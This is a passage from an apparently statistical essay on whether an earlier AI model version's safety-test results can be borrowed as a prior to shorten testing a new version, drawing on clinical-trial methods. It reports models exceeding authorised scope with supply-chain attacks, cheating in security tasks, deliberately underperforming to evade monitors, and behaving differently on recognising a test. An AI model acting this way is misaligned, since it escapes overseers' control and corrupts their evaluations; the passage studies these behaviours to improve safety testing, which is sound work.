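Another method, logit path extrapolation, blends the scores that the model and a variant that rarely refuses use to calculate next-word probabilities. The tester measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request as the original model's share of the blend increases. When the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line, which the tester extends to estimate the original model's rate.

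The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with 200 harmful requests. Among requests that produced no harmful answer in 100 runs, they tried to predict which would produce at least one in 100,000 runs. The method distinguished these requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling.

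This measures how well the method ranks requests, so it doesn't provide an error for the estimated rate. A developer could use the estimate to centre a prior but would have to find the prior's width by checking the method on harms common enough to measure directly. The straight line is also an empirical pattern in one small model. It could be misleading if the variant's harmful answers differ from the original's, because blending in more of the variant would then do little to make the original's harmful answers more likely.

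Importance sampling by steering and interpolation both need access to the model's internals or word probabilities, which a developer has but an outside tester may not. The developer also has to keep any runs of the new model used to form the prior out of the 5,000 test runs, because otherwise the test would count the same evidence twice.

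## What does borrowing save, and what does it cost?

A new version can pass after about 1,370 clean runs instead of 2,994 with the prior Beta(1.2, 2,000.8), which counts each of the earlier version's runs as a fifth of a run.

A bad model is also much more likely to pass the shorter test. A model exactly at the limit has a 25% chance of completing 1,370 runs without a harmful output, compared with 5% for 2,994 runs. For a model at twice the limit, the chances are 6.4% and 0.25%.

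These figures apply when a single harmful output fails the model. A developer could instead check the posterior after every run, up to 5,000 runs. A model with one harmful output would then also pass after about 3,060 runs, and a model with two would pass after about 4,590. Under this rule, a model whose true rate is at the limit would have a 35% chance of passing. With the flat prior, the chance would be 7.6%.

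### Borrowing in a test of fixed length

Suppose the developer completes all 5,000 runs and uses the borrowed prior only for the verdict. With two harmful outputs, the posterior probability that the rate of harmful outputs is below the limit is 96.3%, so the model passes. With three, the probability is 90.3%, and the model fails. Borrowing therefore affects the verdict only by raising the maximum number of harmful outputs for a passing model from one to two.

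| Harm rate | Chance of passing, one harmful output allowed | Chance of passing, two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 74% | 92% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 29% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% |

Borrowing makes a model whose rate of harmful outputs is half the limit more likely to pass than fail, but it also triples the rate of false passes for models at the limit.

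*Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) summarises this trade-off by dividing the chance of a correct success by the chance of a false one. When a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 is compared with a model at the limit, this ratio is about 23 for the flat prior, 8 for the borrowed prior, and 3.4 for the test that ends after 1,370 clean runs. Someone who learns only that a model passed should multiply their odds in favour of the lower harm rate by this ratio. A reader already impressed by the earlier version's record should not count that record again when the new version passes, because the developer has used it to make passing easier.

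### Why no prior can avoid the cost

The extra false passes don't come from a poor choice of prior. Suppose a rule passes any model whose first m runs are all clean. A model at the limit produces m clean runs with probability 0.999^m, so it passes with at least that probability. The prior may help determine m, but once m is fixed, changing the prior can't lower this minimum rate of false passes.

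| Clean runs needed for a pass | Minimum chance of passing at the limit | Minimum chance at twice the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 1,370 | 25% | 6.4% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 2,995 | 5.0% | 0.25% |

The first row describes a developer who borrows so much data that the new version passes without being tested. The last row is the zero-harm test. A developer who promises at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose harm rate is at the limit can't pass any model in fewer than 2,995 runs, however many runs the earlier version had.

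This also applies to methods that borrow less when the new results disagree with the old ones. A bad model that passes after 1,370 clean runs has produced the same results that a good model usually produces. Those results don't disagree with the old ones, so these methods borrow as much as they can.

#### The general result for clinical trials

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth prove a broader version of this in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*. For many simple questions, statisticians know a uniformly most powerful test. Among tests with a given error rate, this one is the most likely to detect a treatment that works, whatever the size of the effect. Results from an earlier trial are already fixed when the new trial begins, so any method of borrowing from them amounts to a rule for judging the new data alone. Such a rule can't beat the most powerful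 test with the same error rate.

In one example, 40 children receive a cancer drug, and researchers want to know whether more than 20% respond. Without borrowing, the drug succeeds if at least 13 respond, and the false positive rate is 4.3%. The researchers then borrow data from a trial in which 12 of 40 adults responded. Counting each adult as half a child lowers the pass mark to 12. A method that chooses the weight from the data lowers it to 11.

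Under the binomial distribution, if the true response rate in children is 30%, as it was among the adults, lowering the pass mark from 13 to 12 raises the chance of success from 42% to 56%, and lowering it to 11 raises the chance to 69%. The error rate also rises, from 4.3% to 8.8% with a pass mark of 12 and 16% with a pass mark of 11. To bring it back below 5%, the researchers have to require a higher posterior probability, 97% for the half-weight method and 99% for the adaptive one. Both changes restore the pass mark of 13, so the chance of success returns to 42%.

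The same thing happens in the standard test if the developer raises the threshold from 95% to 97% under the borrowed prior. A model with two harmful outputs in 5,000 runs fails again, and the test is identical to the one without borrowing. For a test that allows no harmful output, a threshold of 99% would reduce false passes to 4.8% but require about 3,045 clean runs, slightly more than with the flat prior at 95%.

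Kopp-Schneider and colleagues also construct a borrowing method that does worse than no borrowing. It counts the adult results only if the response rate in children is exactly the same as in adults. With a threshold strict enough to control the error rate, the drug succeeds with 12 responses, fails with 13, 14 or 15, and succeeds again with 16 or more. No doctor would accept such a rule, but it shows that borrowing can reduce power under strict error control, where it can't increase power.

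The proof treats the earlier results as fixed. If they were also random and came from the same distribution as the new ones, pooling the two sets could improve both error rates. The paper notes that this would amount to analysing one large trial. This doesn't describe a developer's situation, because the developer already knows the earlier results when it decides to borrow and doesn't know whether the two versions behave alike.

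A developer who accepts strict error control can still use earlier results to choose between equally strict tests. A developer who expects a very low harm rate might choose the zero-harm test, which takes about 2,590 runs on average for a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 but fails that model 26% of the time. Another developer might choose a test that passes a model after 3,677 runs with no harmful outputs, or after 5,000 runs with one. This test takes about 3,920 runs on average for the same model and fails it 8% of the time. Both tests keep false passes at 5%.

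### Averaging the error over plausible harm rates

A Bayesian can object that the false-pass rate at the limit describes one unlucky case. If the earlier version's harm rate was near 1 in 10,000, a new version exactly at the limit would be about ten times worse. Se Yoon Lee makes a similar point about drug trials, where the usual error rate is calculated as if the treatment doesn't work, which is improbable under an optimistic prior. He suggests that regulators may reasonably relax their error limits when researchers borrow data, because strict limits remove the benefit of borrowing.

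The Bayesian alternative is to average the error over plausible harm rates. The developer chooses a design prior, which describes the models that might be tested, and keeps it separate from the analysis prior used to reach the verdict. Golchi and Morita (2026), in *Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing*, split the design prior into cases where the claim is false and cases where it is true. The average chance of success over the first group is the Bayesian type I error, and over the second it is the Bayesian power. They choose the decision threshold and trial size to control both.

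For the standard test, the averaged false-pass rate is the chance that a model passes, averaged over all harm rates at or above the limit and weighted by the design prior. This rate depends heavily on the prior.

| Harm rates of models at or above the limit | Averaged false passes, one harmful output allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the limit | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| Spread evenly up to 20% above the limit | 2.7% | 9.0% |
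| Spread evenly up to twice the limit | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| As in the borrowed prior | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| Known earlier rate of 1 in 10,000, between-version spread of 2 | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| As in the flat prior | 0.001% | 0.003% |

If the borrowed prior is right, the looser test has an averaged false-pass rate of 4.3%, below 5%. It would pass 56% of new versions instead of 41%, and 1.4% of those that passed would be at or above the limit.

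The last row shows that a developer can make the averaged false-pass rate as small as it likes by giving terrible models enough weight in the design prior. The flat prior puts nearly all its weight on models that produce harm very often, and these never pass. The row above it shows a milder form of the same effect. A wider spread makes bad models more probable, but also worse and so easier to catch. Any report of the averaged false-pass rate should therefore include the design prior and the share of candidates that are bad under it.

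In the earlier example, half of the candidates produce harmful outputs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and half are exactly at the limit. About 11% of the models that pass the looser test will be bad, compared with 4% for the standard test. If nine in ten candidates are at the limit, more than half of the models that pass the looser test will be bad.

In *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026) simulated a trial in which an investigator analyses the data with one prior and an outside reviewer judges the design with another. The trial has up to 500 observations and ends in success once the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 95%. When the two priors were the same, the averaged error stayed below 5% even if the investigator checked the results after every observation.

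Even when the reviewer and the investigator shared a prior, more analyses made a declared success less likely to be correct. For one moderately informative prior, the odds that a declared success was correct fell from 332:1 with a single analysis to 22:1 with 500. When the reviewer expected much smaller effects than the investigator, the odds fell from 19:1 to about 2:1. Massonnaud and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the averaged error for every reader, because readers hold different priors. In a model test, the outside reviewer might be a regulator who doubts that the new version resembles the old one.

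Despite their proof, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues favour borrowing when the earlier data are relevant. They argue that a trial takes place in only one real situation, so its decision will be more accurate if the prior information is reliable. They think the important question is whether to trust the prior, and that strict error control is the wrong way to answer it. Their position is reasonable for a children's cancer trial that could never recruit enough patients, but less persuasive for a developer who could buy another 1,600 runs.

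Some researchers openly accept a higher risk of false positives when they borrow data. *Bayesian methods*, a paper on sepsis trials, defends a plan to analyse the Tigris trial with a favourable prior from an earlier trial. It acknowledges that the chance of wrongly finding a benefit will exceed 5% if the treatment has no effect, and adds that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power.

Another compromise is to fix in advance how much the false-pass rate may rise. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022) derives the weight of the prior from the largest error rate researchers will accept. A developer who accepts 10% false passes at the limit could use a zero-harm test with 2,302 runs, which corresponds to a borrowing weight of about 0.085. This is less than half the weight in the running example but still saves nearly 700 runs.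 The agreement would then specify a false-pass rate, which an outsider can check, instead of a weight.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 describes when a regulator might expect each kind of error control, without fully supporting either side. It covers drugs and biological products and isn't binding, and the FDA marked it "not for implementation".

The draft describes three ways to choose the threshold for success. Researchers can set it to keep the false-positive rate below a limit, typically 2.5%. The FDA considers this suitable when they use Bayesian methods in a complex adaptive trial, or when their prior contains no outside information. They can also interpret the posterior probability directly, which requires a prior that accurately summarises what people know. The third way is to weigh the consequences of approving an ineffective drug against those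 of rejecting an effective one.

The standard test with predictive stopping and a flat prior fits the calibrated case. If the developer borrows data, the FDA's draft would allow the sponsor and the agency to agree to look instead at the Bayesian power and the probability that a declared success is correct. The FDA asks sponsors to calculate both under several design priors, including pessimistic ones, to see what happens when the design prior differs from the analysis prior.

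The draft also advises against using the increase in the error rate to measure how much a prior borrows. One reason is that a prior that assumes a benefit is inconsistent with a calculation that assumes none. The other is that adaptive methods borrow less when the new results show little effect.

Neither reason removes the need to report false passes in a safety test. In the running example, the borrowed prior still gives an 18% probability that the new version is at or above the limit, so asking what would happen in that case is consistent with the prior. Adaptive borrowing does not protect against a bad model that happens to produce only clean runs. The false-pass rate may be a poor measure of borrowing, but it still directly measures the public's exposure if the prior is wrong.

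*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, called it a little disappointing that the draft put calibration to the error rate first, but welcomed the alternatives that followed. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports statistician Frank Harrell's objection that combining Bayesian decisions with frequentist error limits creates confusion. Harrell argues that decision-makers need the probability that the treatment works, given the results. RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods* reports that the industry group BIO wanted the draft to state more clearly when calibration is expected and when it is optional.

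Borrowing has already contributed to the approval of a medical treatment. In 2022, the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infections. According to the agency, the main analysis of a late-stage Rebyota trial formally included results from an earlier trial of the same product.

### Borrowing to stop, to decide, or both

The developer can use either prior for the prediction and either for the verdict, which gives four combinations. In the table, the upper predictive cutoff is 95%, the developer checks after every run, and a test stops for futility only once a pass has become impossible. The last row shows the rule that stops the test as soon as the borrowed posterior reaches 95%.

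| Prior for predicting | Prior for the verdict | Clean test ends after | Average runs at 1 in 10,000 | False passes at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | 3,882 runs | 4,050 | 5.0% |
| Borrowed | Flat | 3,618 runs | 3,840 | 5.5% |
| Flat | Borrowed | 3,157 runs | 3,490 | 14.8% |
| Borrowed | Borrowed | 2,653 runs | 3,020 | 16.9% |
| No prediction | Borrowed | 1,370 runs | 1,620 | 35% |

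Using the earlier results only for prediction ends a test with no harmful outputs 264 runs sooner. It also raises the false-pass rate by half a percentage point, because the developer stops with slightly less evidence. The verdict still uses the flat prior, so a full test would allow only one harmful output.

Saving more runs requires using the borrowed data in the verdict, which causes the false passes. With the borrowed prior for both purposes, a clean test ends 1,229 runs sooner than with the flat prior, but a model whose rate of harmful outputs is at the limit passes about one time in six. The rule in the last row saves the most runs because it doesn't account for what a full test would have found.

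Using earlier results to predict the outcome saves only 264 runs, and a test that doesn't use those results saves 205 of those 264 runs. That test passes a model after 3,677 clean runs, or after 5,000 runs with one harmful output, and keeps the false-pass rate at 5%.

The borrowed prior is more useful for deciding when to give up. Under the flat prior, a developer with a 5% futility cutoff fails a model whose first harmful output comes by run 1,117. Under the borrowed prior, one harmful output never stops the test at this cutoff, even if it comes in the first run. It stops the test at a 10% cutoff only if it comes by run 457, and at a 20% cutoff only if it comes by run 1,367. The good model therefore fails less often because of an early harmful output. A test with no harmful outputs is also no longer stopped for futility, because the predictive probability of a pass is already 41% before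 the first run.

The FDA's draft similarly suggests that sceptical priors can prevent trials from declaring success too early, and that enthusiastic priors can prevent them from giving up too early. For the standard test, this means borrowing only for the lower cutoff, which keeps false passes at or below 5.0%. If the developer does borrow for the verdict, it should say so and state the resulting false-pass rate.

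None of the language-model studies described so far combines a predictive stopping rule with a prior built from an earlier version. They are only part of a fast-growing literature, so a published test that combines the two may exist. The savings and drawbacks above come from calculation and clinical trials, and none of the language-model studies measured them on successive versions of a real model.

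### Checking a complete design by simulation

The figures above are exact because the standard test depends only on when the first few harmful outputs appear. More complicated designs, such as those with adaptive weights or several stopping rules, usually need simulation. A developer can check a design before the first real run as follows.

1. Write down the complete design. This includes the maximum number of runs, the times of the checks, the cutoffs, every prior, and the rule for the verdict. If the weight depends on the results, the formula belongs here too.
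2. Choose a set of fixed harm rates on both sides of the limit, for example 1 in 10,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 1,000, 2 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000. The limit itself must be among them.
3. For each rate, simulate 100,000 tests and apply the rules exactly as written. Record the verdict, the number of runs, and the reason for stopping.
4. Calculate the chance of a pass and the average number of runs at each rate. The chance at the limit is the false-pass rate, provided that worse models pass less often, which the results at higher rates will confirm.
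5. Repeat the simulation with harm rates drawn from several design priors. At least one should be pessimistic, with many models at or just above the limit. Record the averaged false-pass rate, the Bayesian power, and the share of passing models that are bad.
6. Run the same simulations for simpler designs, including the fixed test and the design without borrowing.
7. Change the design if necessary and start again, then freeze it before testing the new version.

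Simulating every run separately would be slow, since 100,000 tests of 5,000 runs require 500 million runs for each harm rate. The developer can instead draw the number of runs until the next harmful output from a geometric distribution, by computing ln U / ln(1 − p) and rounding up, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and p is the harm rate. If a rule fails a model at its third harmful output, each simulated test then takes at most three random draws.

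With 100,000 simulated tests, chance moves an estimated false-pass rate of 5% by only about 0.14 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 tests, the margin would be about 1.4 points, which is too large to distinguish some of the designs in the table above. The developer should also check that the program reproduces the known false-pass rates at the limit, which are 4.0% for the fixed test and 16.9% for the design that borrows data both to predict and to decide.

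Massonnaud and colleagues provide a useful model for step 5. They tested every combination of eight priors for the investigator and eight for the reviewer, varied the number of analyses from 1 to 500, and published their code. The FDA also asks for the simulation code, scenarios chosen in advance, and comparisons with simpler designs. For borrowing, it wants the simulations to include cases where the new results conflict with the prior, and the case of no effect.

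A developer who plans to borrow at every release can also simulate the earlier version. The extended simulation would draw the earlier version's harm rate, simulate its 10,000 runs, draw the change between versions, then build the prior and test the new version. This shows how the policy performs over many releases. The developer still needs the simulation that holds the actual earlier results fixed, because those results are already known and the decision is about one new version.

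#### Checking the verdict afterwards

Once the real results are in, the developer can also test how much the verdict depends on borrowing. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (Gu, Guo and Zhang, 2026) proposes eight analyses for trials that use outside data, and three of them are easy to apply here.

Suppose the new version has produced two harmful outputs in 5,000 runs and passed with a posterior probability of 96.3%. The simplest check is to repeat the analysis without borrowing. The probability then falls to 87.6%, so the new version would not pass on the new runs alone. It passes only if the borrowing weight is at least about 0.15, not far below the 0.2 the developer used.

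The remaining check is a tipping-point analysis, which changes the earlier data until the verdict reverses. The earlier version produced one harmful output in its 10,000 runs. If it had produced two, the new version would still pass, with a posterior probability of 95.4%. With three, the probability would be 94.4% and the new version would fail. Two more harmful outputs from a model the developer no longer plans to release would have changed the verdict on the new one. Gu and colleagues recommend openly reporting such a small tipping point as a sign that the conclusion is fragile.

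## Why might an earlier version say little about the new one?

Borrowing helps only if the two versions have similar harm rates. The borrowed prior is too favourable if the new version is worse than the old one, and too harsh if it is better. With a prior that is too harsh, the developer needs more runs than with an accurate one.

Two versions of a model can share a name without being similar. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a result about one system supports a claim about another only if the two match in the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or separate evidence covers the differences. A developer can keep the prompts, settings and judge the same, but a new version is by definition a different object, so the developer needs evidence about how much successive versions differ.

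### How much successive versions differ

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured changes over three successive generations of four open-weight model families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Each family has two transitions between generations, for eight in total. All twelve models answered the same five sets of 200 questions on truthfulness, fairness and safety, each in three formats.

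The scores rose or fell by 8.0 percentage points on average from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points in a simulation where only chance changed them. Nearly half the changes were for the worse. On the two safety tests, the changes ranged from a fall of 8.7 points to a rise of 13.6, with a standard deviation of 7.48 points.

Fan and colleagues conclude that nobody should apply an earlier version's score to a new release without measuring again. Their results are much weaker evidence about rare harms. Both of their safety tests compare yes-or-no answers with labels set by a simple rule, so neither counts harmful outputs. In a set of 200, one answer changes the score by half a percentage point, which is five times the limit in the standard test. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and always chose the most probable next word.

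A developer can't convert the 7.48 points into a spread between versions either. The models gave wrong answers to about a third of the safety questions. Adding 7.48 points to that share multiplies it by 1.2, but would multiply a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 by about 750.

Tests that count unwanted actions come closer to measuring a harm rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run two such tests on successive OpenAI models. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden string by attacking a simulated computer system within fixed rules. A second model flagged every run in which they tried to break those rules. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 tried to break them in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%.

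The other test concerns supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, placed models in simulated security exercises where earlier attempts at a solution had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Each model's instructions covered only a few local networks, and the researchers counted the runs in which it tried to plant malicious code in an outside software project.

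AISI published the result on 28 September 2026. The rate was 0% for GPT-5.5, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29% for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the last two as 6.3% and 29.2%.

OpenAI has published a comparison that found the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra.

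| Unwanted behaviour | Earlier version | Later version | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in security tasks | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.5: 11.4% | 0.8 |
| Cheating in security tasks | GPT-5.5: 11.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% | 1.1 |
| Supply-chain attack | GPT-5.5: 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | no finite ratio |
| Supply-chain attack | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% | 4.6 |
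| Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | 0 |

The two small changes in the cheating rate could be due to chance, since a rate of 14% measured on 475 runs has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The larger changes show that how much a rate varies between versions depends on the harm. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the cheating rate barely changed, while the rate of supply-chain attacks rose from zero to 6.3%. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, results on two tests of whether a model stays within its authorised scope moved in opposite directions. A prior based on Sol's results would have been far too optimistic for one test and far too pessimistic for the other.

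In the hierarchical model, the harm rate has about a 6% chance of rising by a factor of 4.6 or more if the spread is 1, and a 22% chance if it is 2. A rise that large would take any harm rate above about 2.2 in 10,000 past the limit. However, ratios for common behaviours may not apply to rare ones, and AISI's figures don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to elicit attacks and switched off the OpenAI filters that would probably have blocked many of them. GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to open a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

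### What changes from one version to the next

#### Training

AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and concluded that the details of training substantially shape this behaviour. New training data or new safety training can therefore make a prior borrowed from an earlier version wrong. The old results overstate the new model's rate of any harm that safety training targeted and reduced, and may understate its rate of harms that the training did not address or made worse.

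GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved in one respect and worsened in another. OpenAI describes it as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office tasks. But in AISI's simulations it attempted supply-chain attacks far more often.

#### New capabilities

If a new capability makes a harm possible for the first time, the prior borrowed from the earlier version is too favourable. The earlier version couldn't cause the harm, so its record is clean even if it would never have refused.

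Capabilities can appear abruptly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI told models to take administrative control of the company's research systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

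Eleven successes in 11 runs imply a success rate above 76% with 95% confidence, because 0.76^11 is about 0.05. Under a hierarchical prior with a spread of 2, a jump from 1 in 10,000 to 76% has a probability of about 4 in a million. AISI asked for the break-in and had disabled the models' safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do, not how often they cause harm in normal use. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

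More runs of the earlier version can't solve this problem. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the description "green", but it also fits "green if examined before a certain future date, otherwise blue", so past emeralds can't show which description will hold after that date. In the same way, 10,000 clean runs fit both "this model refuses" and "this model is unable to do it", which lead to very different predictions about a more capable version.

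Records of failed attempts can help to distinguish a model that tries and fails from one that never tries. Souly and colleagues, for example, recorded how far each run got, from researching a target to delivering the malicious code.

#### Tools, instructions and safeguards

New tools usually make the borrowed prior too favourable, because they let a model carry out actions that it could previously only describe. New safeguards make the prior too unfavourable. Small changes to the model's instructions can matter as much as new tools or safeguards.

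Souly and colleagues took ten scenarios in which Astra had often attacked outside targets and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. This 6.4-fold reduction is larger than the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the main test. If a developer adds such a sentence between two tests, the old results will overstate how often the new version attacks, and if the developer removes one, they will understate it.

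Even an unchanged test can affect two versions differently. In the same ten scenarios, Astra, the new model, asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The test software answered every question with a standard message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this message as permission. The older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked for permission, so they had no requests for the automatic reply to affect. The reply may, however, have contributed to Astra's attacks.

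#### Training on the test prompts

A developer may correct harmful outputs by training the model on the prompts that produced them. If the earlier version was trained on its own test prompts and the new test uses fresh ones, the borrowed prior is too favourable. For example, if training eliminated harmful outputs on nine tenths of the test prompts and changed nothing on the rest, an observed rate of 1 in 10,000 on those prompts would correspond to 1 in 1,000 on fresh prompts, which is the limit.

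If only the new version has trained on the test prompts, the old results overestimate how often it will produce harmful outputs in the new test. But the new test then makes the model look safer than it would be on other prompts, so a pass is weaker evidence that its rate of harmful outputs is below the limit.

The choice of prompts can mislead a developer even without any such training. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a set of test conversations called the Production Benchmarks, which it built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Choosing prompts on which the old version failed overstates that version's harm rate, so a new version can look better even if both have the same rate overall.

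#### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. OpenAI (2026) uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model reasons about how it is graded or monitored, then acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that under adversarial testing, Astra can deliberately underperform in ways that evade even monitors built to catch this.

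If the earlier version behaved better because it recognised the test, and the new one doesn't recognise it, the borrowed prior is too favourable. If only the new version recognises the test and behaves better as a result, the prior predicts too much harm in the test, but the test result understates the harm in real use. If both recognise it equally often, the old results may predict the new ones well, but both sets of results understate the harm in real use.

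Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that the environment was simulated, and Souly and colleagues' reading of the transcripts suggests that it raised the possibility of a simulation more often than the older models did. Test recognition may therefore explain part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2%, but they could not determine how much. Astra's stated reasons may have been excuses. In one case it called a string fake for being 63 characters long, when the string had the correct 64.

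### Why released versions look safer than they are

Developers release the versions that pass, and some of those passed partly by luck. Suppose a version has a harm rate of 5 in 10,000, half the limit. In a full standard test of 5,000 runs, it produces 2.5 harmful outputs on average, but it passes only if it produces none or one. The probabilities are 8.2% and 20.5%. Among the tests it passes, the average number of harmful outputs is therefore

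20.5 / (8.2 + 20.5) = 0.71,

which is an observed rate of 1.4 in 10,000. The released version looks 3.5 times safer than it is.

If a model's true harm rate is p, the average rate observed in tests it passes is approximately p / (1 + 5,000p). The observed average falls further below the true rate as the model gets worse.

| True harm rate | Chance of passing | Average observed rate in passing tests | True rate divided by observed rate |
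|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 0.7 in 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 74% | 1.0 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 29% | 1.4 in 10,000 | 3.5 |
| 10 in 10,000 (the limit) | 4.0% | 1.7 in 10,000 | 6 |

Stopping early for success makes the effect a little stronger. With the 95% predictive cutoff, when the version with a true rate of 5 in 10,000 passes, its average observed rate is 1.1 in 10,000, because many of its passes come after 3,882 runs with no harmful outputs.

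A prior centred on the observed rate of a released version is therefore too favourable. The flat prior corrects part of the error because it adds one imaginary harmful output to the count. With the flat prior, the average estimate for the same version after a full test is 3.4 in 10,000, still below the true rate of 5 in 10,000. Runs that the developer makes after the release decision don't have this bias, because they didn't influence the decision.

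The selection also distorts comparisons between versions. If the next version has the same harm rate of 5 in 10,000, its 5,000 runs will produce 2.5 harmful outputs on average, compared with 0.71 in the released version's test. The developer may conclude that the model has become worse when the difference is due only to luck.

Estimating the between-version spread from released versions alone creates the opposite problem. Every released version produced at most one harmful output in a full standard test, so they all look alike. The estimated spread will tend to be too small, and the developer will borrow too much data from earlier versions. Including the results of candidates that failed removes this bias.

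### How quickly an evaluation goes out of date

A stored copy of a model has the same harm rate next year if the prompts, settings and judge stay the same. A deployed system is harder to keep constant, because its developer, suppliers and users can all change something.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an AI agent that conducts video job interviews. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimate that critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Relying on the March figure in May would have understated the failure rate by a factor of more than two, and relying on the May figure in August would have overstated it by a factor of 2.5.

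About three quarters of these failures were problems synchronising sound and picture, and a recording fault may have caused some of them. Data on harmful outputs could become outdated at a different rate. The study still gives a reason not to rely on general scores. Around a large update in April, the agent's overall quality score improved by 0.20 standard deviations while its critical failure rate rose by 4.7 percentage points.

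The largest shift in the quality score came around the beginning of June, seven weeks after the last update in the company's change log. Zhang and Esposito can't tell whether the company made an unrecorded change, a supplier altered a model without renaming it, or the mix of interviews changed.

To estimate how long an evaluation remains useful, they treat quality as a quantity that drifts at random. The variance of a forecast h weeks after the last evaluation is

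variance at the last evaluation + q × h,

where q is the variance that one week of unexplained movement adds. They estimate the standard deviation of a week's movement at 0.086, so q is about 0.0074. The standard deviation of the forecast reaches 0.18 after four weeks and 0.25 after eight. After about five weeks it reaches 0.20, the size of the change around the April update. By then, the company could no longer tell from its last evaluation whether a change that large had happened.

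The five-week figure is a rough estimate for one agent, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks. It also assumes gradual drift, but the quality score changed mostly in a few steps. Fan and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a release materially changes the model, not after a fixed number of months, which they say their data don't support. Under that rule, unrecorded changes to a deployed agent wouldn't trigger a new test.

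Published results for an earlier version can also change after its release. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from those published at launch. In September it corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a configuration error. A developer who borrows results therefore has to record which copy of the model produced them and when.

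## Can the test notice that the borrowed data mislead?

A developer who borrows an earlier version's results may not know that the new version has become worse. The new runs could give a warning in the form of a prior-data conflict, meaning results that would be surprising if the prior were right. In the standard test this warning comes too late, because a model that triggers it has already produced enough harmful outputs to fail.

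### Looking for a conflict

The usual check is to calculate, from the prior alone, the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed. A developer might treat a probability below 5% as a conflict between the prior and the new data. Under the borrowed prior Beta(1.2, 2,000.8), the number of harmful outputs follows a beta-binomial distribution, the same kind that the predictive stopping rule uses.

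Under the prior, 1,500 new runs have a 10% probability of producing three or more harmful outputs and a 4.6% probability of producing four or more. The developer therefore sees a conflict only at the fourth harmful output, when the observed rate is 2.7 in 1,000. With 5,000 runs, the developer sees a conflict only at the tenth. The table shows how often models with different harm rates would produce this many harmful outputs.

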